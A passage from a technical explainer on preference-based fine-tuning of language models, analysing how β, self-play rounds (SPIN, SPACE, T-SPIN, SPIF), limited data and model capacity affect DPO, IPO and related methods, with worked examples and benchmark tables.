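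To test this, Won and colleagues prevented it by changing the DPO updates so that the chosen responses became more likely while the rejected ones didn't. They trained Mistral-7B with both versions of DPO on two datasets. On WildBench, a test of open-ended instructions, the modified version scored 1130 with each dataset, below every standard DPO run (1137 to 1149). On Arena-Hard, it was worse than all four standard runs with one dataset and better than one of the four with the other. But it did better than standard DPO on eight question-answering benchmarks. Together with the UltraInteract results, these results favor a pairwise loss for open-ended text. For questions with few correct answers, they favor a binary loss or another loss that keeps the chosen response from becoming less likely.

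That protection depends on the quality of the chosen responses. Chen, He and colleagues give an example in which the model has to count the word "a" in "a green double decker bus sitting on top of a parking lot". The correct count is two, but the chosen response in the dataset says three and is rated 9 out of 10. The model also answered three after NCA training, and it answered eleven after DPO.

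## Setting β and regenerating rejected responses over several rounds

Most of the datasets described so far stay fixed during training, but a developer can also have the model write new rejected responses after each round, so that p− changes with the model. β then affects how much the model changes before it writes the next batch, and a value that works for one round can fail over several.

### How self-play fine-tuning works

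Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) starts from a model already trained to imitate a dataset of good responses. In each round, the current model π_t generates responses to the dataset's prompts. These become the rejected responses, and the dataset's own responses are the chosen ones. A copy of π_t then trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, using π_t as the reference. The resulting model, π_(t+1), generates the rejected responses for the next round.

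Chen and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, prove that π_t is already optimal for every β exactly when it matches the chosen distribution p+. A second theorem says how much the model changes under the logistic loss:

π_(t+1) ∝ π_t · (p+/π_t)^(1/β).

This is the optimum formula with π_t as both the rejected source and the reference. Chen and colleagues conclude that the process naturally converges to p+, but the theorems show only that p+ is where the process can stop, which doesn't guarantee that it gets there.

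The researchers experimented with Zephyr-7B-SFT, a 7B model that other developers had fine-tuned on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 conversations. They took 50,000 chosen responses from the same set. They call these responses human-annotated, although they also report that OpenAI's models produced the UltraChat dialogues. From the second round on, they added the previous round's rejected responses to the new ones, which doubled the number of pairs.

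| Training | β | Learning rate | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | 58.14 |
| One more epoch of fine-tuning | | | 57.23 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 60.80 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 62.12 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 62.97 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 63.16 |
| DPO on 62,000 judged pairs instead | | | 61.31 |

At the time, it was surprising that a model could gain five points from data it had already seen, and that this was more than it gained from judged pairs. DPO on the judged pairs after the fourth round of SPIN still raised the average further, to 64.05.

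The smallest gain came in the round in which Chen and colleagues raised β fiftyfold, which would reduce the gain in any round. They instead take the shrinking gains as a sign that the model had reached its limit. Later work has copied their schedule for β. For example, *FormulaSPIN* (Xie, 2026) uses the same values to train a model that writes spreadsheet formulas.

### The error after each round

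The update formula shows whether the ideal process converges. Define the error of the model on a response as

e_t(y) = log p+(y) − log π_t(y).

Taking the logarithm of the update gives

log π_(t+1) = log π_t + (1/β)(log p+ − log π_t) + constant,

and subtracting both sides from log p+ gives

e_(t+1)(y) = (1 − 1/β) e_t(y) + constant.

The constant is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the log-odds between any two of them. Each round therefore multiplies the error in these log-odds by 1 − 1/β.

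With β = 1, this factor is zero and the model reaches p+ in one round. With a larger β, the error shrinks steadily. When β is between ½ and 1, the factor is between −1 and 0, so the model overshoots p+ in every round but still gets closer to it. At β = ½, the model oscillates around p+ indefinitely, and below ½ the overshoot grows with each round.

In the earlier example with three egg answers, the chosen source writes the long paragraph 10% of the time and the model starts at 20%. The table shows the model's probability of writing it after each ideal round.

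| β | Error multiplied by | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | −0.67 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | −9 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 |

Chen and colleagues set β = 0.1 in most of their rounds. At that value, the model overshoots p+ in the first round and ends up nine times as far from it as it started. It now writes almost no long paragraphs, so in the second round they are far more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. The model then overcorrects until it writes almost nothing but long paragraphs.

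In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that SPIN converges when β is at least 1. In that case, each round multiplies the KL divergence from p+ to the model by at most 1 − 1/β. Their proof doesn't cover the smaller values that people use in practice.

SPIN's habit of reusing the previous round's rejected responses changes the calculation, because p− is then an even mixture of the last two models. When the errors are small, the recursion becomes

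e_(t+1) = e_t − (e_t + e_(t−1))/(2β),

again up to a constant. The process still converges only for β above ½, but with β = 0.1 the error grows by a factor of about 2.2 per round, where fresh responses alone would give 9. The price is slower convergence at good values of β. With β = 1, the error shrinks by about 30% per round and no longer vanishes at once.

### Why a small β can still work

SPIN's benchmark scores rose for three rounds with β = 0.1, so the model can't have followed the ideal path. The likely reason is that training stops before it reaches the minimum of the loss. If a round covers only a fraction k of the distance to the ideal optimum, measured in log-probabilities, the error factor is 1 − k/β. With β = 0.1, the model matches p+ exactly when k = 0.1, and any positive k below 0.2 brings it closer to p+.

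In a short run, the learning rate and the number of steps matter as much as β. The DPO gradient of a pair falls to half its initial weight once the model has moved the log-odds of the two responses by 1.1/β, which is 11 nats with β = 0.1 and 0.22 nats with β = 5. So β sets the point at which training slows down, and the learning rate and number of steps determine whether the model reaches it. In SPIN's fourth round, which used β = 5, the model could hardly move before the gradient faded.

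When Li and colleagues trained a model with SPIN, the gradient's size fell from around 10⁴ to around 10⁻⁴. If most of this fall came from the weights on the pairs, then with β = 0.1 the model had moved the log-odds of a typical training pair by about 180 nats. To match p+, the model should move them only by the difference in log density ratio between the two responses, so 180 nats is an overshoot unless the chosen source and the model really differ by that much.

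A developer can check for overshooting by counting a visible feature, such as bulleted lists, in each new batch of rejected responses. Suppose 40% of the chosen responses have a list, and the model's share goes from 20% to 60% in one round. On the log-odds scale, the error goes from 0.98 to −0.81, so it is multiplied by −0.83. An ideal round with β = 0.55 would have about the same effect, so the process is close to the point where it stops converging. A larger β, a lower learning rate or fewer steps would all help. The estimate is rough because different features can change at different speeds.

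### A binary loss for self-play

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, replace SPIN's pairwise loss with the original binary form of NCE. Let s(y) = log[π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x)], which is the implicit reward with β = 1, and let μ be the number of rejected responses per chosen one. The loss is

−log σ(s(y_w) − log μ) − μ log σ(log μ − s(y_l)),

averaged over chosen responses y_w and rejected responses y_l. The log μ terms correct for the unequal numbers, so that adding rejected responses doesn't shift the optimum. With μ = 1, this is the simple binary loss from the previous section.

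Wang and colleagues prove that the loss has its minimum at p+, and that a model that has reached p+ stays there. They also derive the gradient. In the version that their proof supports, the push on a response y is proportional to

[μπ_t(y) / (π_θ(y) + μπ_t(y))] · (p+(y) − π_θ(y)).

Training makes a response more likely as long as the model generates it less often than the chosen source does, and stops doing so when the two match. These results assume ideal training, in which a single round would be enough. The same is true of SPIN with β = 1, so the theorems give no reason to prefer the binary loss over the pairwise one at that setting.

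In the experiments, Wang and colleagues ran both methods for five rounds on 50,000 UltraChat responses. The table shows averages over ten benchmarks.

| Round | Mistral-7B, SPIN | Mistral-7B, SPACE | Zephyr-7B, SPIN | Zephyr-7B, SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 48.42 | 48.42 | 44.88 | 44.88 |
| 1 | 48.51 | 50.18 | 46.69 | 47.42 |
| 2 | 47.82 | 51.48 | 47.53 | 48.06 |
| 3 | 49.33 | 51.83 | 48.25 | 48.46 |
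| 4 | 48.61 | 52.03 | 47.78 | 48.69 |
| 5 | 48.57 | 52.43 | 47.26 | 49.00 |

SPACE improves in every round on both models, while SPIN peaks in the third round and then declines. The largest gains on Mistral-7B are in following explicit instructions (23.6 to 35.9 on IFEval), avoiding common falsehoods (42.6 to 51.9 on TruthfulQA) and school mathematics (37.7 to 46.0 on GSM8K).

SPACE's advantage over SPIN is much smaller on Zephyr-7B, where the two methods are only 0.2 points apart in the third round. Unlike Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B had already been trained to imitate UltraChat. SPACE's binary loss directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen responses, so part of its gain on Mistral-7B may come from ordinary imitation, as with NCA. Consistent with this, the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose with SPACE and fell with SPIN in the first round on Mistral-7B.

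The comparison may change β as well as the loss. SPACE has no β, which amounts to setting it to 1, whereas the published SPIN recipe uses 0.1 in all but the last round. If Wang and colleagues followed that recipe and kept β at 0.1 throughout, overshooting could explain SPIN's decline after the third round. Running SPIN with β = 1 would separate the effect of β from that of the loss.

### Does SPIN's objective become constant?

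Wang and colleagues explain the decline differently. When the rejected response is identical to the chosen one, the difference between their rewards is zero for every model, so the loss for that pair is always log 2. They argue that as self-play succeeds, SPIN's whole objective becomes a constant, which makes every model optimal and allows training to drift.

This is true of pairs of identical texts, but two sources can have the same distribution and still produce different texts. If the model matches the chosen source perfectly, both might produce the short egg answer half the time and the long one the other half. Half of the pairs then contain two different answers, and the short one is chosen in half of those.

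Suppose training now gives the short answer an implicit reward 1 higher than the long one. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31 on pairs in which the short answer is chosen but rises to 1.31 on the others, so the average over these pairs rises to 0.81. Any gap between any two responses raises the average loss in the same way, because the logistic loss is strictly convex and so, by Jensen's inequality, its average over gaps of d and −d exceeds its value at zero. Only a model with no gaps reaches log 2 (about 0.69), and since probabilities sum to one, that is the unchanged model. SPIN's expected loss therefore has a unique minimum at convergence, and a model that has reached p+ stays there, as with SPACE.

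The argument would hold for a linear loss, where the gain on one pair exactly cancels the loss on its reverse. The logistic loss is nearly linear when β is small, so the concern is partly right. Changing the log-odds of two responses by 1 nat raises the loss by an average of 0.12 per pair with β = 1, but only about 0.001 with β = 0.1. In a finite dataset, some phrases will also be slightly more common among the chosen responses by chance, and the changes in log-probability that best fit these chance differences grow in proportion to 1/β. A model at p+ can therefore drift away from it, but the cause is noise combined with a small β.

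The binary loss has one advantage here, which is that even a pair of identical texts pulls the model back towards the reference. The loss on such a pair is −log σ(s) − log σ(−s), which is lowest at s = 0.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, make the same criticism and propose another fix, T-SPIN. It adds a third response to each pair, written by the initial model before any self-play, and trains the model to prefer its more recent responses to these early ones. This second comparison is meant to remain informative when the first no longer is. T-SPIN also drops the reference model and uses the plain log-probability as the reward.

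On Zephyr-7B, T-SPIN's average over ten benchmarks rose in every round and reached 43.47, while SPIN's peaked at 41.14 in the third round and ended at 40.62. A version of T-SPIN without the early responses shares SPIN's supposed defect, a loss that is constant when the texts are identical, but its average did not decline over the last three rounds (41.63, 41.64 and 41.79).

Convergence theory also cannot explain T-SPIN's stability. Without a reference model, a pairwise loss on two samples from the same distribution is minimized when the model makes every text equally likely. T-SPIN's comparison with the early responses moves this minimum, but generally not to the chosen distribution p+. In the ideal case, T-SPIN would therefore move away from p+ even after reaching it.

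The evidence for SPIN's decline is also weaker than two independent papers would provide. The two papers reporting it share a first author, and their third-round SPIN scores on Zephyr-7B are identical on all eight benchmarks that both report. Their fifth-round scores differ widely. On IFEval, SPIN gets 22.9 in one paper and 11.8 in the other, and this difference alone changes a ten-benchmark average by more than a point. SPIN's average on this model fell by half a point in one paper and one point in the other, so differences between runs could account for much of the decline.

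### Short answers and correct alternatives

Identical pairs are rare for long conversational responses but common for short outputs such as spreadsheet formulas. Xie skips them, which saves computation. With a pairwise loss, skipping them doesn't affect the optimum because they have no gradient.

Rejected responses cause more trouble when they differ from the chosen response but are just as correct. If the dataset has SUM(A1:A5) and the model writes A1+A2+A3+A4+A5, SPIN trains the model away from a correct formula. In another example the roles may be reversed, and Xie describes the resulting gradients as contradictory. Over many examples they would mostly cancel, leaving a preference for whichever form the dataset uses more often than the model does. With few examples, they add noise.

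Xie solves this by running both formulas. Rejected formulas that give the wrong result get full weight, and correct alternatives get at most a quarter of that, rising as wrong results become rarer. On a benchmark of 70,000 formulas, the share of exact matches was 1.9 points above the fine-tuned baseline after one round and eventually 6.7 points above it, with little gain after three or four rounds. The method needs an easy test of correctness, which conversational responses lack.

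### New responses or more of them

A developer with limited resources can use them to train longer on the same pairs, generate more rejected responses per prompt, or run another round. Chen and colleagues and the SPACE researchers each compared longer training with another round. In both studies, more epochs on the first round's pairs soon stopped helping and never matched a second round on new responses.

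The classifier view suggests why. Suppose the model begins most of its answers with "Great question!" and the chosen responses never do. This phrase alone separates nearly all the pairs, so the loss becomes small before the model has learned much else. After a round of training the phrase is gone, so new rejected responses differ from the chosen ones in less obvious ways, such as the cooking time, and these differences now determine the loss. Each round is like one link in the chain of intermediate datasets that Rhodes and colleagues use to estimate a large density ratio.

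Updating the reference model without regenerating the rejected responses is a mistake. If those responses still come from the initial model π_0, each ideal round adds the same amount, (1/β)(log p+ − log π_0), to the log-probabilities. With β = 1, the first round reaches p+ and the second overshoots to p+²/π_0. Regenerating the responses each round prevents this because the density ratio between p+ and the model that generates them approaches 1 as the model approaches p+.

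Generating more responses per prompt was a poor use of compute in the SPACE experiments. The table shows results for Mistral-7B with 50,000 chosen responses on eight H100 GPUs.

| Rejected per chosen response | Hours per round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 51.25 | 51.80 | 51.83 |
| 7 | 18.4 | 51.06 | 51.67 | 51.75 |

Two rounds with one rejected response per preferred response took 8 hours and gave a better result than one round with seven, which took 18 hours. By the third round, this ratio made no difference to the result. Training takes most of the time. At a ratio of 1, generating the rejected responses took 50 minutes of each four-hour round, so regenerating them adds about a quarter to the training time.

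### Self-play as adversarial imitation

Li and colleagues connect self-play to adversarial imitation learning, a method for teaching robots and other agents from demonstrations. It sets up a game between a reward function r and a model π:

max over r, min over π: E_p+[r] − E_π[r] − ψ(r).

The reward function should give high values to the demonstrations and low values to the model's own behavior. The model should make its behavior hard to tell apart from the demonstrations. The penalty ψ limits the reward function and determines which measure of distance between p+ and π the game minimizes.

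In practice, training alternates between two steps. The first fits r to separate the chosen responses from the model's. The second updates the model to maximize r with a KL penalty, which gives π_(t+1) ∝ π_t exp(r/β). SPIN merges these steps by writing r as β log(π/π_t), so that fitting the reward also produces the next model. Li and colleagues show that SPIN corresponds to minimizing a KL divergence with the logistic loss, and total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) with a linear loss.

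Neither version limits the size of the reward. Li and colleagues argue for a limit by proving an upper bound on the game's distance from equilibrium after K rounds. The bound shrinks like 1/√K and grows with the square of the largest possible reward. The theorem doesn't fully match practice, as they partly acknowledge. It applies to the average of the models from all rounds, whereas developers use the last one. It also assumes a linear relationship between reward and objective, and that the network can represent the ideal model and reward.

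Their own method, SPIF (self-play imitation fine-tuning), uses a penalty on the squared reward. The ideal reward is then

r(y) = (1/c) · (p+(y) − π_t(y)) / (p+(y) + π_t(y)),

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c, even for a response that only one source ever writes. The training loss is a squared error that pulls β log(π/π_t) towards 1/c for chosen responses and −1/c for rejected ones. A second term penalizes the square of log(π/π_t) directly.

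The table shows averages over four benchmarks (ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande) after three rounds on UltraChat.

| Model | Start | Fine-tuning | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |

Averaged over five random seeds, SPIF ranks first among the self-play methods on all three models, followed by SPACE and then SPIN, but the differences are small. On the largest model, self-play beats plain fine-tuning by less than a point. SPIN's average on the two smaller models rises in each of the three rounds, which is consistent with the SPACE results, where the decline started only in the fourth round.

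The nominal value of β alone is a poor guide to how large a round will be. In SPIF, Li and colleagues use β = 0.001 and c = 2. Without the second penalty, the loss has a target that would raise the log-probability of a typical chosen response by about 500 nats. With the penalty at its published strength, the target increase is about 1 nat, and near convergence each ideal round halves the error, as SPIN would with β = 2. Yet removing the penalty lowered the four scores on Qwen3-4B by only 0.04 to 1.9 points. If the code follows the formula, the learning rate and the number of steps must have limited how far the model moved in those runs.

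### The imitation ceiling

If self-play is imitation, it can't improve a model indefinitely. Li and colleagues argue that its target sets a ceiling on what the model can reach, and Chen and colleagues list the same limitation. In a longer test on Qwen3-4B, SPIF's average leveled off after the third of six rounds. That fits a ceiling, but a limited network or a fixed set of prompts could produce the same curve.

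The ceiling applies to the distribution of responses to the training prompts, and benchmark scores can rise for other reasons. Qwen3-4B's GSM8K score rose from 84.9 to 88.6 after SPIF training on general conversations. The theory doesn't predict how a model that imitates UltraChat should score on school mathematics.

Within the training distribution, self-play also makes a model worse if it is already better than its target. Suppose the model answers a type of question correctly 95% of the time, and the source of the chosen responses does so 90% of the time. Correct answers are then more common among the rejected responses than the chosen ones, so training favors mistakes. At the ideal optimum, accuracy falls to 90% with β = 1 and to 1% with β = 0.1.

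A single round with β below 1 can make a model more accurate than the chosen source, but self-play doesn't preserve the gain. In the earlier example of ornate and plain answers, the chosen source was correct 90% of the time and the model 60%. One ideal round with β = 0.5 raised the model's accuracy to 98%. In a second such round, the new rejected responses would be correct more often than the chosen ones, so training would lower the model's accuracy back to 60%.

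Delta learning can improve a model beyond the quality of its chosen responses because its rejected responses come from a fixed, weaker model. In self-play, the density ratio becomes 1 when the model reaches p+, so the training signal disappears. With a fixed rejected source, the ratio remains higher for responses that reflect what the chosen source does better, even if the model being trained already outperforms both sources.

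A fixed rejected source puts no ceiling on improvement, but it also lets the model exaggerate every other difference between the sources, as with the 81 bold sections. Repeating such rounds with an updated reference adds the same push each time. Self-play is safer when the chosen responses are clearly better than the model's own. Otherwise, a fixed weaker source is more promising, preferably for one round with a moderate β.

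Chen and colleagues suggest a third possibility, a target that changes over time. For programming, a developer could replace a chosen response whenever the model writes a better program that passes all the tests, which would raise the limit on the model's performance from round to round. The developer would need a way to recognize a better response, so the labels would no longer depend only on where each response came from.

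## How limited data and model capacity change the result

The ideal optimum, π_ref · (p+/p−)^(1/β), requires overlapping sources, unlimited data and a model that can fit any ratio, but real training usually meets none of these conditions.

### A dataset in which no text occurs twice

In a dataset of 50,000 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response of about 300 tokens, no text appears as both a chosen and a rejected response, even if both sources could write the same texts. Each chosen response is preferred in every comparison that includes it, so DPO is fitting infinite preference odds.

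Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, study this case for a model with a separate adjustable score for every response. They prove that, for any β, the loss approaches its minimum only as the margin in every pair goes to infinity. As in the single-pair case, the chosen responses only need a probability above zero. A model can therefore be optimal while putting nearly all its probability on texts outside the dataset, which is an extreme form of likelihood displacement.

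Very small changes in token probabilities can bring the loss close to this minimum. Suppose β = 0.1, and training raises the probability of each token in the chosen response by roughly 8% and lowers that of each token in the rejected one by the same amount. Over 300 tokens, the log-probability of each response changes by about 25 nats. The implicit rewards then differ by 5, and the loss is 0.007.

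β is supposed to keep the model near the reference, but no finite penalty can offset an infinite reward gap. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that small samples cause this problem even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one response to another, three annotators will still be unanimous 52% of the time. A source-labeled pair has only one label, so it always looks unanimous.

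Many models can separate all the pairs, and the optimizer determines which one training moves towards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the standard result for linear classifiers. If the classes are separable, the weights grow without limit under a logistic loss, but their direction converges to the one that maximizes the smallest margin. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) derives the same result for DPO by treating the network as linear near its starting point.

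In this linear case, the pairs that are hardest to separate determine the final direction. β doesn't affect this direction because it scales all the margins equally, and extra copies of an easy pair don't affect it either. This is a problem for source-labeled data, because the density ratio depends on how often each source produces a given response. A phrase that is twice as common among chosen responses might end up with the same reward as one that is ten times as common.

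### Stopping early

The margin stays finite in any training run. Once a pair is well separated, plain gradient descent needs about 2.7 times as many steps to add each further unit of margin as it needed for the previous one. The finished model therefore depends on when training stops.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) describes this with a threshold model. Let Δ be how far training has moved the log-odds of the two responses, and suppose a pair stops moving when its gradient weight, βσ(−βΔ), falls to some tolerance τ. Solving for Δ gives

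Δ = log(β/τ − 1) / β.

This is largest when β is about 4.6τ and decreases on either side. Lowering β can therefore make the model change less, because the gradients are tiny from the start. In an experiment with a fixed learning rate, the final KL divergence per token was highest, at 0.83, with β = 0.002, and was between 0.04 and 0.54 at the three other values tested. The experiment used stochastic gradient descent, so the result may not apply to AdamW.

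*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses correct answers as chosen responses and samples from the reference model as rejected ones. It argues that training far past the optimum, rather than the shape of the loss, can damage a model's stored knowledge. The argument relies on a bound: the optimal model's KL divergence from the reference is at most the reward gained divided by β. This bound is useful only if the reward is finite, so the optimum must be the one for unlimited data. The training loss keeps falling as the model passes that optimum.

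Loss on held-out pairs isn't a reliable guide to when to stop training either. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), Barla, Nevali and colleagues trained several models with DPO on UltraFeedback. The models' win rates against their starting versions rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss did not select the best checkpoint.

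### A finite target for every pair

IPO's squared loss, mentioned earlier, gives every margin a finite target. For one pair it is

(Δ − 1/(2β))²,

so the target is 5 nats with β = 0.1 and half a nat with β = 1.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with two responses, one of which always wins, and a reference model that produces both equally often. DPO gives the winner all the probability for any β, while IPO gives it 62% with β = 1 and 99% with β = 0.1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained small models with three possible responses, and again only IPO stayed near the reference when β was large. They ran no experiments with language models.

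The disadvantage of IPO is that every pair has the same target. With β = 0.1, IPO trains the model toward a gap of 5 nats whether two responses differ in a dangerous dose or only in a comma. With unlimited data, the target for responses a and b becomes (2q − 1)/(2β), where q is the chance that a is the chosen one. For the two egg answers, q is 12/13. If they were the only possible answers and the reference wrote both equally often, IPO would make the short one 69 times as likely as the long one, while DPO with the same β would make it 62 billion times as likely. However, IPO barely distinguishes a density ratio of 100 from one of 1,000, because q is close to 1 for both.

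Fisch and colleagues also found that under IPO, adding evidence that one response beats another can shrink the gap between them. Suppose the data show that a beats b and b beats c. With β = 0.1, IPO's target gap for each pair is 5 nats, so a and c end up 10 nats apart. Adding a pair in which a beats c reduces that gap to 6.7 nats, because the target for the new pair is also 5.

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* gives a theoretical reason to prefer a squared loss, and reports an advantage on a summarization task for IPO, which uses one. The paper's error bound depends on how well the data cover the possible responses and on the curvature of the loss. A squared loss has the same curvature at every margin, while the logistic loss's curvature falls from 0.25 at a margin of zero to 0.007 at a margin of 5, so very different large margins give almost the same logistic loss.

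Fisch and colleagues propose giving each pair its own finite target. They first train an ordinary reward model, then fit the differences in implicit reward to the differences in that model's scores. To test this, they built summarization datasets in which the longer summary was preferred between 20% and 80% of the time. Their methods did better than DPO and IPO when longer summaries were preferred at most half the time. On a dataset without this artificial bias, their best version won 65.8% of comparisons with the starting model, slightly more than DPO's 64.2%.

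With source-labeled pairs, a developer who has both generators' probabilities could skip the reward model and use log(p+/p−) as the target. Fisch and colleagues' theorem for a known reward then gives the ideal formula if the training pairs cover all possible responses. The targets would be finite but could be large. With β = 0.1, if the log density ratios of two long responses differ by 30 nats, the model's log-odds would have to move by 300 nats. For long responses, DPO with a small β may work only because training stops so far short of its target.

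### When the model can't represent the ratio

A network with billions of parameters can easily separate the chosen from the rejected responses in 50,000 pairs, but it can't match an arbitrary density ratio across all possible texts, because there are far more texts than parameters.

Writing one token at a time adds a further restriction. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses cases in which no token-by-token model can reproduce the distribution of a model's outputs that pass a simple check. To choose its first word with the right probability, the model would have to compute what share of all possible continuations would pass.

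*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows that limited model capacity can give DPO a bad result even with unlimited data and preferences that follow Bradley-Terry exactly. In its example, three responses called good, best and bad have rewards 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0. Making the good response more likely than the bad one requires a positive θ, which makes the best response less likely.

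If the dataset mostly compares good responses with bad ones, DPO fits those comparisons and gets the others wrong. The table shows the calculation for β = 1.

| Comparisons in the dataset | Good | Best | Bad | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| All three pairs equally often | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| Good against bad ten times as often as each other pair | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
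| Only good against best | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.20 |

In the third row, DPO has reversed the preference between good and best, leaving the model worse than before training. This happens when at least about 65% of the comparisons are between good and bad, if the other two pairs are equally common.

With source labels, the two sources determine how often each pair occurs. Suppose the chosen source produces the good response 50% of the time, the best 9% and the bad 41%, and the rejected source produces them 30%, 2% and 68% of the time. The log density ratios then match the rewards 1, 2 and 0, up to a constant. The best response has the highest density ratio, 4.5, but neither source produces it often, so 81% of the pairs with two different responses compare good with bad. With β = 1, DPO lowers the probability of the best response from 33% to 22%.

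*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that training selects the model that best fits the preferences, which needn't be the one closest to the ideal model. The same network may well be able to represent a better model than the one selected. The paper adds that a full theory of this case would need new assumptions and proofs.

The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the network can't express. A penalty keeps them from also absorbing the part that reinforcement learning could use to improve the model. In the example, "good" and "best" must therefore get the same number. If that number is 1.5, the model is left to fit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, and θ = −0.5 fits them exactly. The average reward is then 1.20, however often each pair occurs.

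The proof that AuxDPO matches reinforcement learning holds only for large β, and developers usually set β below 1. Even with β = 1, reinforcement learning on the true rewards would reach a θ of about −1 and an average reward of 1.42. AuxDPO moves in the right direction but only half as far.

In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. The model answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. DPO made it worse at history and law. When the model was trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, the scores were closer, at 46.6% for DPO, 47.2% for IPO and 52.0% for AuxDPO.

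These gains may not come only from fixing the capacity problem. The extra numbers can also absorb part of each pair's margin, which would limit overfitting much as IPO does. But AuxDPO also did clearly better than DPO when the researchers trained only the last layer or a small adapter, which fits the capacity explanation.

### Statistical guarantees

Wills and colleagues divide DPO's error into three parts. The first comes from the network's limited capacity and shrinks as the network grows. The second is the mismatch described earlier, when preferences don't fit on a single scale. The third comes from the finite sample. Their theorem assumes that both responses in a pair come from the same distribution, that the ideal reward varies smoothly, that no preference is certain, and that the model's rewards stay within fixed limits. Source-labeled pairs violate the first assumption unless the sources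 are identical, and sources that don't overlap also make some preferences certain.

They also relate the loss to accuracy, meaning how often training shifts the model towards the preferred response of a pair. The accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most

√(2 × excess loss),

where the excess is the gap between the model's expected loss on new pairs and the lowest achievable one. The argument works pair by pair, so it also holds for source labels, although accuracy then means recognizing the source. Guaranteeing accuracy within 10 points of the best requires an excess loss of at most 0.005.

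The bound on the loss is far too loose to guarantee good accuracy on a realistic dataset. With 50,000 pairs, rewards between −5 and 5, and 95% confidence, one term of the finite-sample part alone is 0.12. That allows accuracy to be 49 percentage points below the best, which is about as bad as guessing.

Barla and colleagues study how much of the response space the data must cover. For a model π and a data distribution μ, they measure coverage by summing π(y)²/μ(y) over all responses to each prompt, then averaging over prompts. The result is 1 if the two distributions are the same, and 10,000 if π always writes a response that makes up 0.01% of the data. Guarantees for DPO depend on the largest value over all possible models, including models that write only the rarest response.

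PEPO has a guarantee that depends only on how well the data covers the model one wants to match. It splits the preference pairs into subsets and trains a small adapter on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. It then gives each response the lowest probability that any of the adapted models assigns to it, after rescaling. If one model accidentally gives a response too high a probability, the response therefore stays unlikely unless all the others do the same.

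The proof covers only a finite set of prompts and responses, and the error bound grows with the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1500 possible texts of 300 tokens, so the bound is too large to give a useful estimate of the error. The bound also grows exponentially with the range of the reward. For source labels, that range has no limit when the sources don't overlap.

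In experiments, PEPO's win rates leveled off with enough subsets, while DPO's fell. At their best epochs, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with the starting model on Llama and 87.2% on Mistral, while DPO with an added fine-tuning term won 69.7% and 72.4%. Using too many subsets made PEPO worse on two of the models because each adapter then saw too little data. Barla and colleagues note that their method doesn't produce a single set of weights, so it works best as the last stage of training.

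### Responses that neither source writes

The DPO and IPO losses don't constrain the probability of a response that neither source produces. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that if the data compare only two of three possible responses, the loss fixes the ratio of those two responses' probabilities but doesn't constrain the third. The model's ranking of responses missing from the data depends entirely on how it generalizes from those it was trained on.

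Fisch and colleagues work this out for a model that ignores word order and gives each word a score. Suppose the chosen response is "six minutes in boiling water" and the rejected one is "sixteen minutes in boiling water". Only "six" and "sixteen" differ, so training raises the score of "six" and lowers that of "sixteen". Suppose also that the model can use only the six words in these responses, and that all six are equally likely at first. Once one score has risen by 3 and the other has fallen by 3, the response "six six six six six" has a probability of 40%, while the probability of the chosen response has fallen from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 400,000. A real language model uses context, but the model that put 81 bold sections in its answers failed in a similar way.

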